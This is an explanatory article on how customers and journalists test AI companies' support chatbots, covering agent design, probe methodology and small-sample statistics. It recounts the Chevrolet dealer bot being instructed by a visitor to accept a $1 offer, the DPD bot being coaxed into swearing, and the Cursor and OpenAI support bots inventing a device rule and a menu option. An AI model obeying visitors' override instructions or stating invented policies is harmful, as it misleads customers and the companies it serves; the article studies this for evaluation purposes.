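# How users test the customer-support chatbots of AI companies, and what the failures show

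## How AI companies use AI agents for customer support

A support agent is an AI system that answers a company's customers and may look up or change their accounts. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a conversation. The company connects the model to a search engine for its help articles, its customer records, and a few functions the model can call, and sets a rule for when a person takes over. Older support chatbots matched a customer's words to scripted replies. A support agent writes each reply anew, so it can handle questions nobody foresaw, but it can also send statements nobody at the company has approved.

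AI companies, meaning firms that develop AI models or sell products built mainly on them, have used AI agents to support their own customers. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and also develops AI models. Anysphere makes Cursor, a code editor built around AI, and has belonged to SpaceX since August 2026. Moon (2026) reports a price of $60 billion in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*.

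### One billing message, step by step

Suppose a subscriber writes, "You charged me twice this month. Please refund one." She had moved to a more expensive plan on the 14th, and the second charge was for the upgrade. The billing was correct, but the company may still owe her a refund, depending on its rule for upgrades.

The agent must first establish whose account it is dealing with. This takes almost no work in a chat window inside the product. Claude subscribers, for example, log in and then open the support messenger from their account menu, according to Anthropic's *How to get support*. A phone call comes with no login, so the agent must ask questions and match the answers to a record. The hardest case is a customer who has lost access to her account and needs help because she cannot prove who she is in the usual way. If the agent identifies the wrong account, it may read out a stranger's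 details or refund the stranger's account.

The agent then searches for information to base its answer on. Fin's *AI engineered for precision, speed, and reliability* describes this step in Fin, a support agent that many companies buy ready-made. The software checks the message for safety and relevance, rewrites it as a clearer query, and looks for a prepared answer or an automated workflow that fits. A retrieval model then searches help articles, past conversations and connected systems by meaning, so the words don't have to match exactly. Another model, the reranker, scores the results for relevance, accuracy and usefulness and passes on the best.

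Rewriting the customer's question can lead the search to the wrong article. If "charged twice" becomes "duplicate charge", the search may return the article on duplicate charges, which offers a refund, and miss the article on upgrades, which doesn't. The reranker ranks outdated sources lower, but it can only choose among existing articles. If the company has changed its refund rule and nobody has updated the article, the old rule may well rank first.

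The language model then writes a reply from these passages and the company's instructions. Fin's makers say every output is based on the company's own knowledge base rather than on what the model learned in training, but the design can't guarantee this. A model that receives no passage on mid-month upgrades can still write a fluent paragraph about them. The result is an invented answer, meaning one that presents a nonexistent policy, feature or fact as real. Fin's makers also advertise that its current answering model produces 16.5% fewer hallucinations (made-up statements) than the previous one, which implies that some remain. The software checks the draft for accuracy and safety before the customer sees it, but this check can pass a wrong answer, most easily when the article behind the answer is itself wrong.

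To do anything besides produce text, the agent must call a tool, which is a function in the company's software. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as "refund" with an invoice number and an amount, and ordinary code carries it out. The agent also needs a tool to read a subscriber's invoices. Without it, the agent can state the rule on upgrades but cannot see that the subscriber upgraded. The model may name the wrong invoice, or the call may fail while the reply tells the customer that her money is on its way.

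Whether a support agent can issue an improper refund depends largely on where the company puts the authorisation check, which tests whether the customer is entitled to the action requested. Ordinary code that compares each refund with the customer's account and the refund rule will block an improper request, whatever led the model to make it. If the only safeguard is a line in the model's instructions, a customer who persuades the model to ignore that line can get the refund.

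Escalation means passing a case to a person who can decide it. Fin uses a separate small model that compares the conversation with guidelines the company has written and decides whether to hand over, offer to hand over or carry on. Fin reports that this model is over 98% accurate. Escalating too often leaves staff with work the agent was supposed to take off them, while escalating too rarely produces dead ends, conversations in which the agent cannot solve the problem and no person takes over. A dead end can also follow a correct decision to escalate if the company has nobody available to take the case.

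More than one vendor uses this sequence. OpenAI (2026) describes a billing case in much the same order: understand the request, verify the customer, look up the account, apply company policy, take an approved action. Small error rates add up over this many steps. If each of six steps went right 97% of the time, and the errors were independent, all six would go right in 0.97⁶, or about 83%, of conversations. Real steps are not independent, and a later check sometimes catches an earlier error, so the number is only an illustration. The customer sees only the reply, so if it is wrong, neither she nor a journalist who reads her screenshot can usually tell whether the search, the model, the records or the refund rule caused the error.

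### Who runs which agent

In 2024 Anthropic chose to buy its support agent, Fin, from the customer-service software company Intercom. According to Intercom, Anthropic wanted a supplier that specialised in customer service and a system that could go live within a week, and it wanted to keep its own people on AI research. Fin's *AI-first by design*, a later case study, describes the agent handling many subscription, billing and account matters from start to finish with live account data, and Anthropic extending it to refunds and account changes. The agent answers first, and whether a customer can then reach a person depends on their plan and role. Intercom has since renamed itself Fin, after the product, and Salesforce (2026) completed its purchase of the company in September 2026.

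OpenAI builds its own customer-support agents. Its support team started with a simple question-answering program, then added actions for refunds, invoices and incident lookups, and uses the same components for chat, email and phone (OpenAI, 2025). In July 2026, OpenAI began selling agents like these to large companies under the name Presence. Presence also runs OpenAI's English-language phone line, where it verifies callers, uses their account records and, by OpenAI's count, resolves 75% of issues without a person.

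Fortune reported in April 2025 that Cursor was using an AI bot to answer email sent to its support address. In an undated thread on the company's forum, *How to get a human reply*, customers describe answers signed by "Cursor's AI Support Assistant"; the thread does not identify the model or a supplier. Two published figures about support at Cursor do not measure the agent that writes to customers. Nolan (2025), in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*, reported chief executive Michael Truell's statement that the company had automated roughly 80% of support tickets from its own employees. Fisher and Hudson, in *How technical support at Cursor uses Cursor*, write that over 75% of support interactions run through Cursor itself, by which they mean that human support engineers investigate problems inside the editor.

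Meta has gone furthest in letting an agent act on users' accounts. Its *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) acknowledged that its support "hasn't always met expectations" and announced a test of an AI support assistant on Facebook. In March 2026, Meta released the assistant in the countries where its Meta AI chatbot is available (Meta, 2026). The assistant could reset passwords on Facebook, with Instagram to follow, and in some cases it also helped people in the US and Canada who could not log in. Meta's *Customer support* also lists regaining access to an account and changing its contact information among the supported tasks. These tasks determine who controls an account, so mistakes are much more serious than billing errors. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Meta confirmed in June 2026 that a flaw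 in an AI tool had led to unauthorised access. Meta still continued to extend AI support, and in August a separate assistant became the primary support path for outside developers, according to *Meta AI Developer Assistant Now Available for Developer Support* (Lieberman, 2026).

### Which model Fin runs on now

Reports from 2024 that Anthropic's support agent ran on Claude were correct at the time. Intercom's *Fin 2* announced that year that Fin had moved to Claude and that Anthropic had chosen Fin. Anthropic's staff said they bought Fin partly because it ran on Claude, whose quality and safety they trusted.

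In March 2026, Intercom replaced Claude Sonnet 4.0 with its own model, Apex 1.0, as Fin's core answering model, according to the company's *Announcing Fin Apex*. About 100% of English-language chat and email conversations then ran on Apex 1.0. Fin now uses Apex 2.0 to write answers and a sister model, Apex for Procedures, to reason through tasks with several steps, which could well include a disputed upgrade charge.

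Intercom did not mention Anthropic's account by name, and it may have made an exception for Anthropic, the obvious customer to ask for one. But the figure of "about 100%" makes that unlikely, so a Claude subscriber who writes to Anthropic in English probably gets an answer that Claude did not write. Intercom said in the same announcement that it still used Anthropic's models elsewhere in Fin. A bad answer from Anthropic's support agent in late 2026 is therefore poor evidence about Claude, and somewhat weaker than the same answer would have been in early 2025.

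### Why the agent can be weaker than the model

A model is the trained program. A deployed agent combines a model with the articles, records, permissions and rules that the company has given it, and the model may not be the company's best or even its own. For several reasons, the agent in the help window may be less able than the very capable model a user has worked with all day, even though the user may reasonably expect the same ability.

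Cost is one reason to use a smaller, specialised model for customer support. A support agent handles enormous numbers of short conversations, and its operator pays for each. Fergal Reid, who leads AI at Fin, told the podcast Chain of Thought that the company had been spending $250,000 a month on GPT for a single summarising task, and saved nearly all of it by switching to a much smaller model it had trained for the job. When Intercom launched Apex, it argued that the leading laboratories' models are more intelligent than customer service requires.

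A smaller model is not necessarily worse at customer support. Apex 1.0 resolved slightly more cases than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.5, according to figures its vendor shared with VentureBeat. But the vendor was testing its own product, and an average over ordinary questions would not show whether a model that handles password resets well does badly on the strange requests that people tend to send when they set out to test a support agent.

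Often, though, the trouble lies outside the model. Reid attributes most of Fin's improvement to the systems around the core model, such as retrieval and reranking. Soon after the 2024 launch, Anthropic's support staff spent a week reorganising help content and doubled the number of snippets, short prepared texts for Fin to draw on, and the share of conversations that Fin resolved rose by 5.5%. Neglecting this content for a few months while the product changes can presumably lower that share by a comparable amount.

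Support agents need access to internal records as much as to help articles. According to Fisher and Hudson, when a customer asks why a button is disabled, Cursor's human engineers can search the whole codebase, event logs, subscription and privacy settings, internal chat and engineering tickets. The public help centre doesn't contain the cause, so an agent that sees nothing else cannot find it, however good its model. OpenAI gives each Presence agent only the knowledge and system access its job requires. This is sound security practice, but it also leaves the agent with nothing to look up when a question falls just outside that job.

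In the forum thread *How to get in touch with a human being at cursor?*, a poster who appears to work for Cursor explains that most of the team have no access to billing, because people make mistakes. The company has at least as much reason to deny that access to a language model. As a result, a support agent may interpret a refund request correctly but be unable to issue the refund. That is irritating for the customer, but it may reflect careful design, and it would be a mistake to count it as a failure of intelligence.

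### What is special about AI companies' customers and products

Many industries now use AI support agents, and AI companies are a small but revealing part of that group. Cursor's customers are mostly programmers, and Anthropic and OpenAI both serve developers who build on their models. These customers often recognise a machine-written reply and know what to type to find the chatbot's limits. The products also change unusually fast. Anthropic's support staff told Intercom that new features and models regularly cause spikes in questions. Each release can also make a help article wrong on the day when most people need it.

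These companies also tell the public that AI can do this work. OpenAI sells Presence on that basis, and Anthropic publishes a case study in which the bank bunq automates over 80% of its support tickets with help from Claude. Isabel Larrow of Anthropic's support operations said that if a customer has a poor experience with the company's own use of AI, "we're failing to represent ourselves in the right way". When a support agent at such a company fails, the company cannot easily make the usual excuse that it did not understand the technology.

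The same features mean that these companies' agents may not be typical of support agents in general. A water utility or an insurer changes its terms less often, so its help articles go out of date more slowly. Its customers are also less likely to post transcripts where programmers will share them, and that alone probably makes AI companies over-represented among published failures. AI companies have also grown quickly with few staff. Cursor had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue by late 2025 with little more than 300 employees, and Anthropic's support team began as one person. An older firm with a large call centre has far more people to take over cases from its agent.

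Meta fits this picture least well. Most users of its support agent are members of the public who want their accounts back, and the agent is more like a bank's than like Cursor's. Anthropic uses Fin, a platform shared by more than 30,000 companies. A defect in Fin's shared models could affect any of those companies, while an outdated article in Anthropic's help centre misleads only Anthropic's customers.

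## What counts as a user test, and what one test can prove

Much of the public evidence about support chatbots comes from people who wrote to one and published its reply. A user test is an exchange in which someone outside a company finds out, on purpose or by accident, how its live support chatbot behaves. That person may be a subscriber with a billing problem, a reporter checking a rule, or a thief trying to get into someone else's account.

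### Three kinds of user test

In an accidental test, a customer brings a real problem and learns something about the agent while trying to solve it. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy tickets at full price and apply for a bereavement refund afterwards. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal and won, according to the University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026).

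Customers usually ask because they don't know the answer, so they are unlikely to recognise a wrong one. Moffatt found out because he tried to claim the refund. Someone who got the same advice but never made a claim would never learn that it was false. In accidental tests, customers therefore notice a dead end immediately, but they discover an invented answer later, if at all.

A probe is a user test made on purpose, with a message chosen to show a particular behaviour. A good agent should answer an ambiguous probe by asking for a missing fact, checking a record or admitting that it does not know. "Will I get my money back if I cancel?" is an ambiguous probe if the answer depends on the plan. Ordinary customers often leave out facts like this, so if the probe gets a bad reply, they could easily get the same one.

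An adversarial probe tries to make the agent do something its operator forbids, such as swearing or changing the email address on a stranger's account. Few customers would send such a message, and many successful probes only embarrass the company. They matter to customers when the forbidden action affects their money or accounts, because a single determined stranger could then harm them.

One person's discovery can turn into a collective investigation. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) traces several cases in which users noticed something odd, publicised it, and then formed and tested hypotheses together. When Twitter's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces, users posted more pictures as evidence for and against. Twitter had tested the cropping for bias before using it. Another company's team spent months removing gender and racial bias from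 its image-captioning software, and learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". These cases concern social bias, but users succeeded because they brought situations the designers had not thought of, and they do the same in customer support.

### How user tests differ from professional testing

Professionals also send difficult messages to AI systems, sometimes the same ones users send. Their tests differ from user tests in who chooses the cases, who can see inside the system and who records the results.

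| Method | Who chooses the cases | Who sees the internals | Who keeps score |
|---|---|---|---|
| User test | The customer or tester | Only the company | Often nobody; otherwise the tester |
| Professional red-teaming | Testers, within a scope the company sets | The company, and testers as far as it allows | Usually the company |
| Security research | The researcher, sometimes within published rules | Usually only the company | The researcher shows the flaw; the company confirms it |
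| Audit in the strict sense | An independent auditor, guided by a standard | The company and the auditor | The auditor |
| Benchmark | The benchmark's makers, in advance | Whoever runs it, at least as far as the agent's recorded actions | A fixed scoring procedure |

Red-teaming is a structured search for flaws by people who think like adversaries. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), it typically takes place in a controlled environment with the developer's collaboration. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that OpenAI decides whom to invite, which version of the system they get and how they should document their findings. The company then works out which findings violate its policies, and can turn the useful ones into automated tests. A customer who takes a screenshot of a support chatbot has no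 such help, but she is using the finished product. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that only testing after release fully captures the safeguards in production, and that its findings come after the public has had access.

Security research overlaps with adversarial probing. A security researcher usually tries to demonstrate an exploitable flaw precisely enough for the company to reproduce and fix it, while someone playing with a chatbot may stop at the first funny reply.

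Writers use "audit" in both a loose and a strict sense. Shen and colleagues apply it to any testing, formal or informal, of whether an algorithmic system does social harm, so a good series of probes could qualify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves it for rigorous third-party assessment against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. That paper covers the developers of the most advanced AI and their safety claims, not support chatbots, but its criticism of tests of public products still applies: outsiders often cannot tell exactly which conditions produced a result, or whether it generalises.

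*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that people who can only query a system and read its output cannot scrutinise it nearly as well as people who can also examine its workings, its documentation and the company's internal test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that querying has the advantage of accurately showing how the system behaves in practice. Both points apply to support agents. A transcript is excellent evidence of how the company treated a customer, but poor evidence of why, as with the disputed upgrade charge.

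A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way, which lets people compare agents on equal terms. The US standards agency's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but adds that these benchmarks cannot meet every aim of evaluation. A benchmark's makers must also think of the cases beforehand, which an accidental test does not require.

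### The Chevrolet and DPD chatbots

Two incidents made testing companies' chatbots a public pastime. In December 2023, Chris White, a musician and software engineer in California, was looking at electric cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a local dealer, when he saw that its chat window was "powered by ChatGPT". He asked the bot for a Python script to see how general it was, and it wrote one. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) describes how White's screenshots spread and led other people to try their own requests.

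One of them, Chris Bakke, told the bot to end every reply by declaring it a legally binding offer, however ridiculous the question. He then offered $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, and the bot accepted. VentureBeat's *A Chevy for $1* put the starting list price at $58,195. Business Insider noted that the agreement was not binding. Bakke had supplied the most damaging sentence in the exchange himself. His transcript is good evidence that a visitor's instructions could override the dealer's interests, but it gives no indication that an ordinary shopper would get an absurd price.

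Fullpath, the company that supplied the bot, had the logs, which the pranksters did not. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, said people had tried for hours and failed far more often than they succeeded. Business Insider read some of the logs and confirmed that the bot often turned down silly requests. In a statement to The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot*, Fullpath counted over 3,000 attempts in one weekend and said its software had "thwarted every attempt". That can be true only if success is defined narrowly, perhaps as the theft of dealership data, which the same sentence mentions. If writing Python for a car shopper counts as a failure, the bot failed at least once. Fullpath gave the public the number of attempts but no usable count of how many succeeded.

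The DPD case began as an accidental test. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician, asked the British delivery firm's chatbot about a missing parcel. The chatbot could not find the parcel, pass him to a person or give him the call centre's number. He told Sky News, in remarks reprinted by Barrhead News, that he was so frustrated by what it couldn't do that he "tried to find out what it actually could do". He asked for a joke, then for a poem about a useless chatbot. Eventually the bot called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. It refused to swear at first but, by Futurism's count, did so after two more requests.

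DPD disabled the AI part of its chat. In the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, the company blamed an error after a system update the day before, and said it had used AI in the chat successfully for years. Beauchamp's post had 800,000 views within 24 hours. Most of the attention went to the swearing, which did him no harm. The failure that affected him as a customer was that the bot didn't help him at the start, and a bot that never swore could have failed him in the same way.

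### How to build a careful probe

Suppose a company called Tern sells a transcription app. According to its help page, unused minutes roll over to the next month for customers who pay annually and expire for those who pay monthly. A tester writes, "I have 40 minutes left this month. Will I lose them?"

The tester knows the rule and has saved a copy of the help page, so she can recognise a wrong answer and prove it later. The only fact she has left out is how she pays. The question is also harmless, because it doesn't ask for anyone else's data and no answer will cost Tern any money.

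Before sending anything, she writes down what will count as a pass. The agent passes if it asks how she pays, states both rules, or checks her account and gives the right one. It also passes if it admits it doesn't know and offers a person. It fails if it states one rule as though it applied to everybody. Without this list, she would be setting the criteria after seeing the replies, and might fail a clumsy but correct answer because a screenshot of it would get attention.

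The third way of passing doesn't establish that the agent read her account. If it replies, "Your minutes roll over", and she does pay annually, it may have guessed. She can check by sending the same message from two accounts, one on each kind of plan. An agent that gives both the same answer has not used the billing record, while one that repeatedly answers both correctly very probably has.

She also needs a version with no details missing: "I pay monthly and have 40 minutes left. Will I lose them?" If the agent gets this wrong, the fault is probably in the help article, the search or the model's reading of the article, since the question wasn't ambiguous.

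Every repeat should start in a fresh session. A language model's reply depends on the earlier messages in the conversation, so a second attempt in the same window partly tests the effect of the first. Even a new session may not be fully independent if the company's software stores records of earlier contacts. Using several accounts, or asking friends to send the message from theirs, is a better check.

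Repeats are necessary because an agent can give different answers to the same words. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, one of them a simulation of customer service, and ran each task five times. Where the model allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in the output, to zero. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs. They also prepared five rewordings of each task with the same meaning, and models differed considerably in how well they handled them. Identical repeats and rewordings measure different things, so a tester should record them separately.

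A system that succeeds once can still fail often. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a strong agent that operates a computer through its screen completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. (The chance of succeeding in all of k attempts is written pass^k.) A support agent may well be more consistent, since answering a question about minutes is easier than clicking through software. The result is still a reason not to treat one good answer as a pass, as is Beauchamp's transcript, in which the chatbot at first refused to swear.

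Finally, the tester keeps the whole transcript, including the greeting and any links or buttons the agent offered. She notes the date and time, the channel, whether she was logged in, and her subscription plan, which may determine what the agent can do for her. At Anthropic, for example, the plan affects whether a customer can reach a person. With these notes, a reader who gets a different answer a month later can see which conditions have changed.

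In 2024, reporters at The Markup tested MyCity, New York City's chatbot for business owners, with questions that the law already answered. They asked whether an employer may take workers' tips and whether a shop may refuse cash. The bot said yes to both, although the law forbids both (*Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024). The questions included all the facts the bot needed, so they tested its accuracy but not how it handled ambiguity. Readers could check the bot's answers against the law instead of relying on the reporters' judgement. In January 2026, New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would shut the bot down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

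### What a small number of probes can show

A single published transcript proves that a failure can happen, provided the transcript is authentic and complete. Showing that it happens often requires knowing how many conversations someone looked at, how they chose them, and how many of those went wrong.

Suppose the tester sends her message to Tern's agent 20 times and it passes every time. If the true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 passes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, she sets that chance to 5% and solves for p:

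p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

So a perfect score in 20 probes still allows a failure rate of about 14%, or one conversation in seven. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect, and the same formula applies here. The rule of three, a shortcut, divides 3 by the number of probes, which gives 15%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and at 20 its estimate is slightly too high.

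A short test can easily miss a failure that affects many customers. If a chatbot fails 1% of the time, 20 probes have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of catching at least one failure. More than four in five testers who each ran 20 probes would find nothing. At the same rate, a million customer conversations would include about 10,000 failures.

| Probes, all passed | Highest failure rate still allowed (95% confidence) | Chance of having caught a 1% failure rate |
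|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1% |
| 5 | 45% | 5% |
| 20 | 14% | 18% |
| 100 | 3% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |

Few customers will send 300 messages about leftover minutes, and a company might reasonably object if they did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) offers a partial solution for people who can query a model heavily. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will appear at up to a thousand times as many queries. It needs fine-grained probabilities, which someone typing into a help window can hardly obtain.

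If one of the 20 probes fails, the observed failure rate is 5%. The textbook error bar, which relies on a bell-curve approximation, runs from about −5% to 15%, but a failure rate can't be negative. If no probes fail, the bar shrinks to nothing, as if 20 passes had proved that the chatbot never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real results from a 20-question benchmark of tool use. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation for large samples.) They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval for one failure in 20 runs from about 1% to 24%, which better reflects how uncertain the result is.

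Small samples can show much more when failure is common, because a few tests may be enough to establish that a bot often gets a question wrong. The MyCity bot once told a Markup reporter, correctly, that landlords had to accept housing vouchers. When ten staff members then asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer, according to The Markup's *Businesses are being told to break the law*. If those ten conversations were independent, the true error rate for that question at that time was at least 74%, at 95% confidence.

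These figures apply only to the question the tester asked, from her kind of account, in that period. A tester who asks about leftover minutes twenty times learns almost nothing about how the chatbot handles refunds. Twenty different questions cover more topics, but they give a failure rate for all customers only if their mix resembles what customers ask, and testers tend to choose hard questions. Horwitz had a fair point when he said that most visitors to a dealer's site ask about a brake light or a service appointment.

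Adversarial probes need another calculation, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Suppose each attempt on a chatbot has one chance in a thousand of working. After 3,000 attempts, roughly the number Fullpath counted, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. A vendor could truthfully report that its agent had resisted 99.9% of attacks even if a user had a screenshot of one that succeeded.

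How much the failure rate matters depends on the harm. A company whose agent is occasionally rude needs to know how often this happens before deciding what to spend on the problem. But one authentic case showing that an agent can give a stranger control of an account is reason enough to act. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the same argument from safety engineering, where a system with rare catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than one that fails more often but harmlessly.

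### Reasons to doubt a published transcript, and the replies

People publish conversations that are funny, alarming or infuriating, and rarely those in which the chatbot simply answered correctly. Selection can also happen within a single test, if someone tries 50 messages and publishes only the one that worked. Drug regulators face a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to estimate how common a side effect is. The reports still help investigators decide what to examine.

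A support transcript can show that a failure is possible. But people choose which transcripts to post, so counting viral posts doesn't give a failure rate. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing every attempt, including the uneventful ones. A few journalists did so in the Chevrolet affair. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reports that the attempt failed, and The Autopian's reporter also failed with an electric Blazer.

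Forgery is a more basic worry, because anyone can edit a web page's text in their own browser and take a screenshot. A genuine screenshot can also mislead if it leaves out the message in which the tester told the agent what to write. When The Autopian tried to check the Chevrolet screenshots about a day after they appeared, the bots refused everything unrelated to cars. The Autopian therefore said in *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Recommended Fords, Gave Free Access To ChatGPT* that it could not definitively prove the story.

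The company can usually confirm whether a conversation is real, since it has the logs. In The Independent's *Delivery firm's AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company*, DPD confirmed that the conversation came from its customer-service chatbot. This admission is strong evidence because DPD had good reason to deny the story if it could. It is weaker evidence for DPD's explanation that an update caused the swearing, because outsiders couldn't check that or how the bot had behaved before the update.

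If the company stays silent, the next best evidence is an independent repeat of the test. Quartz asked the MyCity bot two of The Markup's questions and got a similar wrong answer about tips but a correct answer about housing vouchers. The repeated error on tips makes it very unlikely that The Markup made up its result or that the error was a one-off. The correct answer on vouchers does not show that The Markup was wrong, because its own staff had already got different answers to that question.

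An agent can also change between the original test and the repeat without any public notice. Within a day or so, Fullpath released an update that detected and banned pranksters. After The Markup's first story, its reporters twice asked MyCity a question that a tenant lawyer had posted, using his exact words, and got two replies very different from his. One contained a disclaimer they had not seen before, and they suspected that the city was altering the bot. A failed repeat is therefore weak evidence that the original was forged, and it gets weaker each day. Testers can address this by having several people ask at about the same time and recording when they did. Professional testers have the same problem. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a later version of the system may no longer show the risks their red teams found.

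A tester may not know whether a person or a machine replied. The Autopian pointed out that a customer who exchanged text messages with Quinn, a BMW dealer's AI, had no way of telling what it was. Mistaking a person for a machine is just as easy, since a tired employee pasting a prepared paragraph can look very much like a chatbot. A signature such as the "AI Support Assistant" on some of Cursor's emails helps, and so does a statement from the company. Asking the agent about itself is less reliable. The MyCity bot told The Markup that visitors could use its replies as professional advice, although the MyCity page warned them not to. If it remains unclear who or what replied, the transcript still shows what the company's support channel told a customer, but it shouldn't be counted as an AI failure.

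## Invented policies and features

An invented answer states a policy, feature or fact that doesn't exist. To a customer, it looks much like several other unwelcome replies that have different causes. Suppose the support agent at Tern, the imaginary transcription company, tells a subscriber that she can give leftover minutes to a colleague. The agent has invented a feature if Tern never offered this. But if Tern offered it until last spring and nobody deleted the help article, the agent is repeating outdated information, which Tern can fix by editing one page. An agent can also give a true answer to the wrong question, such as explaining how to share a transcript. And if it tells a monthly subscriber that her unused minutes will expire, it is stating a real policy, even if she dislikes it.

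A tester can usually tell whether an agent invented a policy or feature by looking for it in the current help pages, the terms of service and archived copies of both. If she finds nothing, the agent may still be right, because companies also enforce unpublished rules. Cursor had such a rule in the spring of 2025, which makes its agent's answer, the best-known invented one, harder to classify than most reports suggest.

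### Cursor and the one-device rule

In April 2025, programmers noticed that Cursor logged them out when they switched computers. One of them, who posted on Reddit as BrokenToasterOven, wrote to customer support and received an email signed "Sam", which gave no sign that Sam was a machine. *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) quotes the email's explanation that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

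Other users believed the rule was real. They called it "asinine" and said they were cancelling, including one who ran ten machines at once and did not want ten subscriptions. About three hours later, the company replied in the thread that it had no such policy and that a "front-line AI support bot" had given the answer. eWeek identifies the writer of the reply as Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder. He added that Cursor had recently changed how it secured sessions (the records that keep a user logged in) and was investigating whether this had caused the logouts.

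Truell later gave a more specific cause on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. He blamed a race condition, a fault that appears when parts of a program finish in an unexpected order. On very slow connections, Cursor opened extra sessions that crowded out the real ones. He said Cursor had released a fix, refunded the user who complained, and begun labelling AI replies to support email.

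Posts on Cursor's forum support much of this explanation. In *[BUG?] Multiple Active Sessions Created When Logging In*, users describe more than ten sessions appearing after a single login in version 0.48.9, and say that going back to 0.48.7 fixed the problem. A user in *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices* had two Cursor windows open on one computer and could keep only one logged in, which a limit on devices could not have caused. The extra sessions match Truell's account, but none of these users mentions a slow connection, so his description of the trigger may be incomplete.

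Cursor confirmed that an AI agent wrote the reply, that the reply was wrong, and that a software fault led to the complaint. The evidence for the size of the damage comes from what users said. In *A customer support AI went rogue*, Goldman (2025) reported a wave of cancellations, and Cursor did not respond to a request for comment. Nobody has published a count of lost subscriptions or of customers who received Sam's explanation. The AI Incident Database also lists reported cancellations, but its entry cites only Goldman's article, so it is not independent evidence.

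Most accounts leave out that replies on Cursor's forum had described a device limit before Sam's email. In *2nd Computer on PRO license?*, a customer asked whether one subscription covered two computers. A reply in the company's voice said yes, but that Cursor limited how many devices could be logged in at once. Another customer asked for this to be stated in plain English on the pricing page, and was told that the policy probably wasn't written down anywhere because it might change. A later reply gave the maximum as three devices, not used at the same time. A list of related topics under danperks's *Two account one user, how?* (2025) dates the last activity in the *2nd Computer* thread to 27 March, more than two weeks before the email.

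Customers had already read such advice as a stricter rule without any prompting from Sam. In *Unable to login*, someone advised a locked-out customer to close Cursor on one computer before opening it on another. The customer took this to be a term of service that should appear in bold on the payment page. In the auto-logout thread, a one-line reply against simultaneous use led another customer to ask whether Cursor was crazy to have such a rule.

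People kept giving this advice after the scandal. When v-machine asked what the policy was in *macOs with virtualized Fedora*, two forum helpers recommended using one machine at a time. Someone replying in *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously* warned that Cursor's system might treat simultaneous use as abuse and log the customer out of one device.

Truell was right that customers could use several machines, but there was also an unwritten limit on using them at the same time. Sam's answer was still invented, since Cursor did not restrict a subscription to one device, but it looks more like a distortion of existing advice than a complete fabrication. The agent's search may have found similar advice in old support conversations, though only Cursor could establish that from its logs. If so, publishing the actual limit might have prevented the error with less effort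 than improving the model.

### A menu that ChatGPT did not have

Six months later, OpenAI's support bot invented a feature while helping a journalist, Tiernan Ray, who described the exchange in ZDNET's *OpenAI's own support bot has no idea how ChatGPT works* (Ray, 2025). The test was accidental at first, because Ray had a real problem. He paid for ChatGPT Plus and used the app on an iPad Pro, where it stopped responding every time he enlarged its window to either of the two biggest sizes. The same thing happened on a second iPad.

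The support agent inside the app suggested closing and reinstalling it, which did not help. It then told Ray to report the bug through an option in the account or help menu, which it said would send useful logs to the developers. Ray looked, but the option wasn't there. The app had a "Report" command in the menu of each chat, but it was for flagging content such as violence or criminal activity.

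When Ray pointed this out, the agent agreed with him and said that users could report only individual messages or chats. He then emailed OpenAI's support address about the bug. The automated reply sent him to the same nonexistent option, with the same remark about logs. When he objected, the system acknowledged the error. The repetition makes a one-off slip unlikely, though it is less surprising given that OpenAI's chat and email support use shared components.

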